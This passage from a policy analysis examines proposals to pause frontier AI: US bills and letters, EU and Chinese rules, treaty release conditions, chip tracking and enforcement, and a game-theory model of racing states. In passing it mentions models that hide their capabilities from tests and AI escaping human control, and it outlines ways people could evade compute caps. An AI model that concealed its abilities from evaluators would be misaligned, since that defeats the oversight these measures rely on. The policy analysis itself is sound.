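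The bill penalises developers who break its rules, so its definitions matter. In November, the libertarian magazine *Reason* argued that the bill would criminalise today's AI, because products already in use have some of the precursor traits. Congress could narrow the list of traits, but developers could then avoid it more easily. Casar has since named a smaller measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. Lawmakers would have to decide where such self-improvement begins, since AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

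Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a different pause in March. Their bill would stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed further laws to protect the public. Both houses would have to pass those laws, and then either the president would have to sign them or two-thirds of each house would have to override a veto. An agency could not lift the pause by finding that AI was safe or that the regulator was ready.

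The pause in the data centre bill would therefore be harder to end than the one in the superintelligence bill. Under the Senate's present rules, 41 of its 100 members can usually block a bill, so a minority could keep construction paused even if most of Congress wanted it to resume. Commercial whaling has been paused for four decades under a similar rule. Supporters of the data centre bill could reply that elected legislators, not a committee of experts, should decide a question this important.

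Unlike a pause on training alone, the March bill would limit new computing capacity and so reduce the overhang that could make a pause dangerous to lift. But companies could still train models in existing data centres, install better chips there or build new centres abroad, so the bill would restrain AI mainly by making it more expensive.

### What the new Congress may do

Neither bill has become law. Both will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and members would then have to introduce them again. Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects the new Congress to put AI at the top of its agenda, hold hearings and issue subpoenas. The news outlet Transformer thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but it would still need Trump's signature.

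Committees can investigate without the president's consent. They could demand the August framework, the tests behind Lutnick's letters and the exact terms of Anthropic's promises, and hear secret material in private. That would let outsiders learn whether the department had a test in June.

A law that replaced one-off letters with a regular procedure might attract support from both parties, since members of both signed the June 18 letter to Lutnick and criticised his department at Kessler's hearing. Anthropic has also asked for such a law. Congress could also attach a restriction to the annual budget, as it did with mitochondrial donation in 2015. This may be the easiest way to impose a pause against a president's wishes, because vetoing the budget over one clause would risk shutting down the government. But Congress might then keep renewing the clause whatever experts advised, as it has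 with the clause on mitochondrial donation.

### The European and Chinese powers

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a power much like the one Lutnick claimed, but with a written procedure. Developers don't need approval to release a general-purpose model, but they must notify the Commission if it may pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's AI Office can then demand documents and test the model. Under Article 93, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

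The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. A developer that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must state its grounds and normally has to give the developer at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency it can act first, but must then hear the developer and promptly review the decision. The developer can also go to court.

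If Amazon had taken its report to the European Commission, officials could have opened a "structured dialogue" with Anthropic. The company might have offered the same classifier, and the Commission could have made that offer legally binding and closed the case. This is also bargaining, but it ends in a formal decision that a court can review. The main weakness is that the AI Act doesn't specify what a developer must show to return a withdrawn model to the market. The Commission may also be slow, as it has been with dangerous chemicals, and delay would keep a withdrawn model off the market longer.

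Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. In practice this covers public chatbots, which cannot be released until the regulator approves them.

Chinese officials use a more definite test than American officials do. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 lists 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and violations of privacy. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

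China's regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, so it does give permission. But it mostly checks whether a chatbot's answers are lawful and politically acceptable. A model could pass easily and still be able to break into computers, and the regulator does not assess whether society would be better off with it. China's system is therefore a working example of licensing, where release is prohibited unless the regulator permits it, but not of Hanson's committee.

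| Measure | What it can stop | Who decides | What ends the stop | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Access to a named model | The commerce secretary | The secretary's own finding, with no published test | Used in June, on disputed authority |
| US order of June 2 | Nothing by itself | The NSA director, on which models it covers | Access for testing lasts up to 30 days | Voluntary, with an unpublished framework |
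| White House accord | Nothing by itself | Each company | Not applicable | Voluntary, with first deadlines on December 31 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Development of advanced AI | A new federal department | Rules and reviews are in place; the ban on superintelligence never ends | Not law |
| Data centre moratorium bill | Construction of AI data centres | Congress | A further law | Not law |
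| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Sale of a model in the EU | The European Commission | A Commission decision, which a court can review | In force |
| Chinese registration | Public release in China | The internet regulator | The service passes the assessment | In force |

The European and Chinese rules largely exempt research and development before a model reaches the market or the public. A laboratory in Paris or Beijing could therefore train a dangerous model and test it internally without permission from regulators. Lutnick's June letter restricted internal work slightly more, because it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models they had helped to build, but it didn't stop the company's American employees from training new models.

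## Rules for ending an international pause

Commerce Secretary Lutnick ended the June halt by signing a letter. An international pause would have no such official unless governments created one, and they would have to agree on who could lift the pause and for what reason. Finke studies how limits on AI would end, which most people who propose limits have focused on less than the limits themselves, and notes that some people see the lack of agreement on this as an obstacle to any treaty.

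### How earlier treaties ended

Finke surveyed nine treaties on weapons and the environment. None provides for the whole treaty to end when a condition is met, such as a finding that the danger has passed. They mainly set out how a country may leave while the danger remains.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the largest warships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It came close to a pause on battleships, since with a few exceptions no member could start building one for ten years from November 1921. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan extended this "naval holiday" to the end of 1936. The treaty itself could not end before that date, but any member could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice, without stating a reason. Japan gave notice on December 29, 1934, according to the treaty records of the UK Parliament, two days before the deadline for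 ending the treaty in 1936. Britain began building two battleships on January 1, 1937.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It had no end date, and the two countries reviewed it every five years. Either could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, according to the text in the Federation of American Scientists' (FAS) *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*. The United States gave notice on December 13, 2001, and withdrew six months later, according to FAS. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered defence against terrorists and hostile states.

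Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty required members to decide, 25 years after it took effect, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, contains no option to let it lapse at that point. The members chose indefinite extension in 1995 without a vote, according to the fact sheet *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2011). A country can leave on three months' notice. Only North Korea has done so, and many members do not accept that its withdrawal was valid.

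The first two treaties therefore ended because one member acted in its own interests, and a scheduled review made the third permanent. These outcomes fit Hanson's view, but the comparison is a little unfair, because governments never intended the spread of nuclear weapons to resume once someone had made it safe. The survey is better evidence that the people drafting an AI pause have no tested release condition to copy.

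### What a release condition has to do

Finke judges possible conditions for ending a pause by four criteria. The most important is accuracy: the condition should be met when the risks have fallen enough and not before. It must stay accurate even if companies or opponents of AI try to manipulate it. Another criterion is verifiability, which means that every government can tell whether the condition has been met. Accuracy and verifiability often conflict. A date, for example, is easy to check but has little to do with danger.

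A condition should also leave each government enough sovereignty that it will join and keep its promises. The last criterion is precedent, since governments may trust a condition that has worked before. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less frightened governments would care more about their freedom to leave.

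Finke considers seven kinds of condition for ending a pause, some of which require no judgement about AI. Governments could set no condition, and under general treaty law they could still end the pause if all consented. They could set an expiry date and hold a conference to vote on an extension. Or they could let any country withdraw if extraordinary events threatened that country.

Other conditions depend on what happens during the pause. Governments could wait for a period without serious AI incidents, or for progress in "preparedness", which includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI-assisted cyberattacks or mass unemployment. They could also wait until they had set up a single global project to develop AI, which would remove the race between companies. But if a particular country had to belong to the project, that country could keep the pause in force by refusing to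 join.

Governments could also impose limits immediately and let a later body work out the condition for lifting them. The closest precedent is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments agreed to study the ozone layer before they knew what to restrict. They set binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would reverse the order, because AI changes too fast for governments to study the problem first.

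| Release condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
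| A later body specifies the condition | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

These ratings are Finke's own judgements. Finke rates precedent for having no condition as medium here but as low in the text of the paper. At least two of the other ratings look too generous.

Finke rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable, but medium would be a fairer rating. The AI Risk Repository database lists 370 AI incidents for 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Governments would have to decide whether to blame the AI or its user for those 211, which Finke acknowledges is often unclear. They would also have to decide how serious an incident must be to count. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could even cause an incident on purpose.

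A clean record would also prove little. If existing models caused a serious incident once every two years on average, there would still be about an 8% chance of five years without one. The record would cover only models already in use, while governments would be deciding whether to allow stronger ones.

Preparedness is the right thing to measure, but a particular measure of it can be badly wrong, so its high rating for accuracy depends on how governments define it. They could, for example, agree to end the pause once well-paid testers fail to make a capable model produce harmful answers. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and none got harmful answers to every question in the test. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have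 lifted the pause because of safeguards that were about to fail.

### Five years, two more years and four months

Finke recommends an agreement that runs for five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose release conditions. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The governments would then need to agree to them. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

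Finke bases the four-month notice period for withdrawal on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips to match the leading members and started building a data centre to house them, a member that gave notice at that point would be free to resume by the time its rival could begin training. The member could stay ahead because it would already have data centres. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

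The same four months would also apply to a member that only wanted to get ahead. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains political scientists' argument that a right to leave makes countries more willing to join, while a long notice period protects the other members from a sudden, opportunistic departure. Four months would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements that Finke cites.

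Finke gives no reason for choosing five years, or for the further two. Five years is a familiar interval in arms control, and it would give a new organisation time to hire staff and propose conditions. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that a five-year halt might not be enough to solve alignment, though it might reduce the risk substantially. Two more years would help only if the governments were already close to agreeing.

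A fixed cap on training compute would also become less restrictive during those years as training methods improved. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the rate cited in MIRI's draft, a run at the cap after five years would produce a model that would take about 240 times as much compute to train today. After seven years, it would be about 2,200 times as much. To keep the limit on ability constant, the new organisation would have to cut the cap by two-thirds each year, or restrict research into better methods, as MIRI proposes.

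### The conditions in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft agreement has no end date. Its commentary suggests that leaders might lift the restrictions after alignment researchers had built a record of solving problems in their field over several years, and experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. Leaders would also need strong controls on misuse and the spread of dangerous AI, and a cautious, globally monitored project to develop superintelligence. They could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. MIRI's researchers say the details are open to debate, and the agreement's articles on duration and revision include none of these conditions.

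Those articles give the decision to an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, which could amend the agreement by consensus. If the two disagreed, the agreement would not change. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the council would hold a review conference every three years. Other members could attend and recommend changes, but the council would not have to adopt them.

In MIRI's draft, a technical body under the council could raise or lower the limits on training compute unless either government vetoed the change. It could also allow larger runs for narrow purposes such as medicine or safety testing, but permitting superintelligence would require an amendment.

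Some critics say the draft lacks an exit plan. Its defenders reply that the governing body could judge "safety cases", documented arguments that a particular system is safe, once developers could write convincing ones. People will know more by then, so it makes sense to leave the technical standard open. But Hanson doubts that the body would ever accept a safety case, and an open standard makes refusal easier. Without settling the science, the draft could meet part of this objection by requiring the technical body to answer each safety case by a fixed date and say in writing what was missing, as the Food and Drug Administration does when it puts a drug trial on hold.

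MIRI would make leaving much harder than Finke would. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still act against it. MIRI wants these barriers because one departure could start a race. But a government that feared an outside rival would gain nothing by leaving without the hardware it needed to compete, so it might cheat instead, or refuse to join. MIRI concedes that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

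### Pauses triggered by a failed test

*Coordinated pausing* (2023), an early proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, tied the start and end of a pause to the same kind of evidence. Developers would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work, and the other developers would be told so that they could pause related work too. The developers would then study the danger, add safeguards, and resume work once the safeguards met a set standard.

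Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pause by AI developers. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, or hire a common auditor whose findings would bind them all. Alternatively, the law could require both the tests and the pause. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* similarly describes a treaty under which governments would pause AI when public AI safety institutes found the risks unacceptable.

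These pauses would be easier to end than open-ended ones because everyone would know what had caused them. If a model had helped a tester design a dangerous virus, the developer could show that it no longer did so. The halt of Fable 5 roughly followed this pattern, though without an agreed test. The approach is weaker if the developer runs its own tests, since it could choose easy ones, or if a model can hide what it can do.

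A test-based pause would also start late by design. If a finished model fails its tests, the dangerous capability already exists, and someone could steal the model. MIRI points out that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which takes more intrusive powers. Coordinated pausing would therefore suit dangers that developers can detect early and repair, but it would protect much less against a sudden jump to superintelligence.

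### How the default rule changes the result

Suppose five governments must decide whether to end a pause. The evidence is encouraging, and each has an 80% chance of favouring an end, independently of the others. The chance that the pause ends is about 33% (0.8⁵) if all five must agree, and about 94% if a simple majority is enough.

If the pause lapses unless all five governments agree to extend it, and each independently has a 20% chance of wanting an extension, the chance that all five want one is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. The pause therefore ends about 99.97% of the time.

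The outcome is very different when the evidence is discouraging. The last column of the table shows the results if each government has only a 20% chance of favouring an end to the pause.

| Rule | Chance the pause ends if each government is 80% likely to favour ending it | Chance if each is 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree to lift it | 33% | 0.03% |
| Four of the five must agree to lift it | 74% | 0.7% |
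| A majority decides | 94% | 6% |
| All five must agree to extend it | 99.97% | 67% |

If all five members must agree to lift the pause, they will almost never end it too early, but will usually keep it after most of them think it should end. If all five must agree to extend the pause, it will usually lapse even when the evidence is bad. Both mistakes are fairly rare under majority rule. Requiring four votes, which is close to the whaling commission's three-quarters rule, is a cautious compromise.

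Real governments do not form their opinions independently. If all five followed the same evidence and always agreed, the pause would end 80% of the time under every rule in the first column. The rule matters more when disagreements last. If one government would never favour lifting the pause, it could never end under a unanimity rule, but it would still end about 82% of the time under a majority rule. A government with a veto might also demand something unrelated, such as lower tariffs, in exchange for its consent.

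Unanimous agreement also becomes less likely as members are added. If each of the two governments on MIRI's council had an 80% chance of favouring an end to the pause, they would agree to lift it 64% of the time. With three more members, that would fall to 33%. MIRI would keep the council small partly for this reason. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries would sign, for a total of 33 governments. If the two-year extension needed all of them to agree, and each had a 95% chance of favouring it, it would pass only about 18% of the time. Finke suggests that a smaller group of signatories could approve the move to the next phase if unanimity seemed too unlikely. The same group could decide on the extension.

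### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause is the simplest protection against a pause that nobody remembers to end. Governments must act by a known date to extend the pause, so a minority that wants it to continue cannot keep it in place by doing nothing. But this works only if renewal takes some effort, and the American clause on mitochondrial donation is easily renewed each year.

A sunset clause can also end a restriction that governments still need. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two countries used the extension, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026, although nobody had found that the weapons had become less dangerous.

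Companies that expect a pause to lapse on a set date can buy chips, build data centres and plan large training runs in advance, just as Britain prepared to build battleships as soon as the naval limits ended. Finke notes that governments might have to tighten the limits to cover these preparations. Lobbyists would also know exactly when to put pressure on governments.

Governments could reduce these problems by requiring an independent report on the evidence several months before the date, followed by a recorded vote. They could also make each renewal harder than the last, so that a pause could last many years only if support for it grew. The first extension might need a majority, and the next four votes out of five. If each of five governments had an 80% chance of wanting to extend, the first extension would pass 94% of the time and the next 74%.

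### Experts or governments

Finke considers letting a council of experts decide whether AI has become safe enough. The council might estimate the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the pause, and end the pause if pausing no longer reduced the risk much. (Finke writes that the council would end the pause when pausing reduced the risk substantially, but this must be a mistake, and it would be disastrous in a treaty.) But governments may disagree with the experts about how much risk to accept, or how to weigh unemployment against extinction. If they expect to be overruled on such questions, they might not join the pause.

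Governments could instead give the council a list of technical problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and ask it only whether researchers had solved them. One candidate is building AI with a mathematical proof that it meets its safety requirements, though many developers consider this unachievable. Experts are well suited to judging a solution, but if governments put the wrong problems on the list, the pause could end while the main danger remained.

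Governments have the authority to weigh benefits against risks, and they can consider public opinion. But they may ignore a favourable finding by experts, as the whaling commission did, or lift the pause because of an election or a trade deal. A compromise would let the experts' finding take effect unless a large majority of governments rejected it within a few months. The International Seabed Authority has a similar rule for mining plans. Such a rule would prevent one government from blocking the end of a pause, but governments would fight much harder over which experts to appoint.

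When the evidence is unclear, putting the burden of proof on developers could prolong the pause after the danger has passed, and putting it on supporters of the pause could end it too early. Developers could bear the burden for the first several years, while researchers worked on tests, and supporters of the pause could bear more of it later. This shift would be reasonable only if the tests had improved by then, because time alone doesn't make an unfamiliar technology safer.

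### Loosening in steps and tightening again

Finke proposes raising the compute cap in steps, which would avoid releasing the whole overhang at once. Each increase would have to account for improvements in training methods. If the cap rose tenfold a year while methods became three times as efficient, companies could train models as if the cap had risen thirtyfold and methods had stayed the same.

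Each step is also another chance for a veto. If five governments had to approve three steps unanimously, and each had an 80% chance of favouring each step, all three steps would pass at the first attempt only about 3.5% of the time. With majority votes, all three would pass about 84% of the time. Governments could instead approve the whole schedule at the start and let each step happen automatically unless a test found a problem. This would avoid repeated vetoes, but the schedule could continue despite a warning sign that the test did not measure.

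Gradual release is much safer if somebody can reverse it. Finke's recommendation gives nobody that power. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would last only 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. A false alarm could therefore stop companies' work for a month at most, but the United States or China could also block a justified extension to protect its own companies.

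A longer emergency period would allow more time to investigate but would also give one official more power over a large industry. Requiring the council's approval before any tightening would prevent abuse but might take too long. Even a fast decision could come too late, because lowering the cap stops new training runs but doesn't affect models that companies have already trained. Governments should therefore demand stronger evidence for a step that could produce a model they couldn't withdraw than for a step they could easily reverse.

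## The powers needed to enforce a global pause

Rules for ending a pause matter only if governments can keep it in force until then. Hanson thinks worldwide enforcement would take "scary huge" powers. Their reach into ordinary life would depend mainly on how many people and machines the enforcers have to watch, and that number could grow during the pause.

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is a good example because it covers everything from chip factories to military strikes. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could add at most 10²³ FLOP of training to an older model, and would need permission for any run above 10²² FLOP. Most of the treaty's other powers are meant to stop people from evading these limits.

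### Watching chips and data centres

The mildest power is tracking new chips. In 2025 Nvidia designed most of the world's AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML made the machines that print them. Under MIRI's draft, monitors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. This would make it hard to buy new chips secretly, and few ordinary people would notice the tracking.

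Tracking production would miss chips that people already own. MIRI estimates that smugglers had probably brought 100,000 to a million H100s into China by 2025. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip, which MIRI uses as its unit of computing power.) Governments would therefore have to register every existing cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips but might have to move them into a monitored building and use them remotely. Officials would search for hidden clusters using sales records, satellite images and electricity data. They might also visit aluminium smelters, which use about as much power as a large data centre, to check that nobody had converted one.

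| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time it needs to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When officials should have found it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

The search for clusters starts with the largest because they could break the limit soonest. The deadlines for this search come from an appendix to the draft treaty and conflict with the treaty's main text, which gives governments 120 days to register every cluster. The appendix is more realistic because small clusters are hard to find, and 16 H100s fit in two servers.

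Inspectors would then check what the registered chips were doing. With 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one does, so a data centre with slow cables could serve customers but not train models. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the work the operator had declared. This would catch an operator who secretly trained a model in a registered building. But it would also bring foreign officials into companies' data centres and perhaps those of armies and spy agencies, so MIRI would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites.

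A government could request a surprise inspection of an unregistered site, and the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. The Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, which is a serious gap because the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites. MIRI modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Under MIRI's version, the two countries would have to rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies to check on each other.

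The limits on training go further, because officials would decide in advance which work could proceed. A developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to show the coalition its code and data, and could use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing. If the model showed worrying abilities during training, the coalition's technical body could pause the run. These checks are meant to guard against developers who understate the size of a run or use a better method without disclosing it. They would also let a Chinese official hold up a medical model in Boston, although the technical body could exempt kinds of work it considered safe.

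### Restricting research and protecting informants

Better training methods would weaken any cap on computing power, so MIRI's proposal would restrict research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many small sites. Research on specific uses, such as diagnosing disease or designing drugs, would stay legal. Governments would interview AI researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations.

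MIRI admits that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". The restriction would be severe but would directly affect fairly few people. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employed about 5,000 technical staff in 2025, and that about 70,000 people attended the top AI conferences. The United States has restricted ideas before. Under a 1946 law, information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone who has never worked for the government. After the Soviet Union collapsed, other governments paid its weapons scientists to do peaceful research. AI research would be harder to divide into safe and dangerous kinds, since a better way to train a model of proteins might also work for a chatbot.

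Inspectors can't see a secret project inside a military base, but the people who work there can report it. MIRI's draft would forbid retaliation against informants, cancel confidentiality agreements that stop them from speaking, and offer them and their families asylum. These protections intrude on almost nobody, though paying informants could make colleagues distrust one another. Informants may also not come forward for years. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, and Western governments learned how large it was mainly from a scientist who defected in 1989.

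### Countries that refuse

Some countries might stay out of a pause to overtake those that join. Members of MIRI's proposed coalition could buy AI chips from one another fairly freely, but they would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to outsiders. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with trade sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

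If those measures failed, any member with "credible evidence" of such a project could use force against it, whether the project was in a member country or outside the coalition. The member could sabotage the project by hacking, seize chips or bomb data centres. The draft requires the member to treat force as a last resort, say publicly what would make it stop, and take no territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

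These conditions are weaker than they look. Nobody would have to approve an attack in advance. The Executive Council would review it afterwards, but the council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. The draft also treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a university that ran a slightly oversized experiment would qualify, although bombing it would clearly break the rule that force must be proportionate.

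MIRI argues that an explicit threat would deter governments that wrongly thought superintelligence would benefit them. But a country with nuclear weapons might not back down, and bombing its data centres could start a war as terrible as some of the AI disasters the agreement is supposed to prevent.

MIRI does not expect governments to accept all of this at once. In its example of a staged start, the American and Chinese leaders first make a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections. Next they exchange confidential reports on their data centres and warn each other before large training runs. Only in the third stage do they negotiate binding limits and test inspections together. MIRI gives no dates for these stages, and chips would keep spreading during the talks.

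### Building the limit into the chip

The "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* relies more on hardware and less on inspectors. In one version, each chip sits in a tamper-proof case with a small supervising processor that counts the operations it performs. The processor attaches a "receipt" to every result so that the total for a training run can be counted correctly across thousands of chips. When the total reaches the cap, the chips stop. Engineers would need several years to develop this.

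A quicker method is to license chips. Each chip would stop working after a set number of operations unless its owner obtained a new licence. Manufacturers could probably add this limit to many existing chips within a year by updating their built-in software. But owners might refuse the update, and skilled attackers could forge licences.

A permitting body could pause AI by refusing to renew licences and permit it by issuing new ones. If the body did nothing, the pause would start automatically as budgets ran out. An automatic pause would be dangerous if hospitals depended on models running on the same chips, so the body would need a separate licence for existing uses.

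*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds identity checks for people who rent large amounts of computing power, like the checks banks run on their customers. Governments could also set quotas for chip production, as the United States does for controlled drugs. The paper's ten mechanisms include neither a ban on research nor the use of force. Leaving these out would make the plan easier for governments to accept, but lowering the cap would then be the main way to deal with better training methods. Experts would revise the cap regularly, and each revision would subject more companies to it.

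### What a limit on training compute catches and misses

A cap works best against a company that wants to train a much larger model with known methods, because a building full of chips is hard to hide.

The cap on training compute becomes less effective as training methods improve. A single H100 would need 32 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. If training efficiency tripled every year, the rate in MIRI's draft, then after five years the same chip could train an equally capable model in 48 days.

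To keep unregistered clusters as weak as they were at the start, governments would have to lower the limit on their size at the same rate, from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. They would then be tracking single chips, and eventually people's own computers, which even MIRI considers morally undesirable.

A ban on research could delay this. If it slowed improvement in methods to 1.5-fold a year, the limit would take almost seven years to fall to a single H100, rather than two and a half at the threefold rate. But methods can also improve suddenly. MIRI cites an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind modern chatbots, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2. Another such invention would cut nearly five years from the seven. Hanson's tenfold figure for the yearly fall in costs isn't directly comparable with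 these rates, because it includes cheaper chips as well as better methods.

People could also split a large run among many small sites. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s could together reach the cap in about a week if communication between them caused no delay. Real clusters would face some delay, but less than they used to. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a 2025 experiment in which Google DeepMind trained a model across separate sites with about a hundredth of the usual communication capacity and got comparable results. The experiment also suggests that limiting the connections between chips is less likely to prevent training.

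The cap leaves existing models in use. MIRI counted 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. At the time, MIRI thought that using these models would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. By May 2026, however, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code. Inspectors would now have to check how people used existing models, as well as whether anyone was training new ones. They might have to read ordinary users' work to tell whether anyone was using a model for banned research.

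### Earlier attempts at worldwide control

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the safer ones. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock once the system was working.

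The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before inspections began, and it refused to give up its veto. The commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union later blocked it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Baruch's authority would have kept a powerful technology under worldwide control and decided which uses to allow, which makes it much closer to Hanson's committee than any existing body is. Governments never created it because each side wanted the other to take the first risk. MIRI's plan avoids the dispute over vetoes by giving the United States and China one each. This makes the plan more acceptable to them, but the coalition could not punish either country without that country's consent.

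Governments settled for a weaker system of nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now monitors more than 700 declared sites with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to MIRI's draft. The agency is much better at watching declared sites than at finding secret ones. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret bomb programme, partly at a site the agency visited regularly. In 1997 the agency introduced a stronger agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared activity, but each country chooses whether to accept it.

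Finding a violation does not by itself end it. In 1992 IAEA samples showed that North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant in Iran. Sanctions, sabotage and a 2015 agreement followed, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have built them. That is a respectable result, but a pause on superintelligence would have to do better if, as MIRI thinks, even one would be too many.

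The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for denying chips to countries that stay out of a pause. Its members banned imports of the main ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members in 1990 and exports to them in 1993. South Korea, which had been expanding its own production, joined in 1992, partly because it feared losing export markets. Poorer members also got extra time and money to switch. Eventually every country joined. But joining became fairly cheap because companies soon found substitutes for most of the chemicals. A country that gave up advanced AI would have no comparable substitute to buy.

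Cheating on the Montreal Protocol also leaves evidence in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned chemical were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after Chinese authorities acted. A secret training run leaves no such trace, so inspectors would have to find the building or someone who worked there.

### When a pause would serve each country's interests

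A country is less likely to cheat on a pause if cheating would leave it worse off. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when two rival states would keep a pause purely out of self-interest. One co-author, Anthony Aguirre, has campaigned against building superintelligence.

In the model, each state either pauses or races. Racing improves a state's chance of building superintelligence first. But if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the system, which harms both sides. The result depends on four variables:

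- The capability gap between the states determines how likely each is to win if both make the same choice.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, is measured against the value of winning safely, which counts as 1.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, determines how much a lead or a burst of speed affects who wins. When it is high, luck matters more.

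A mutual pause is stable if neither state would gain by racing while the other paused. For each state, this requires

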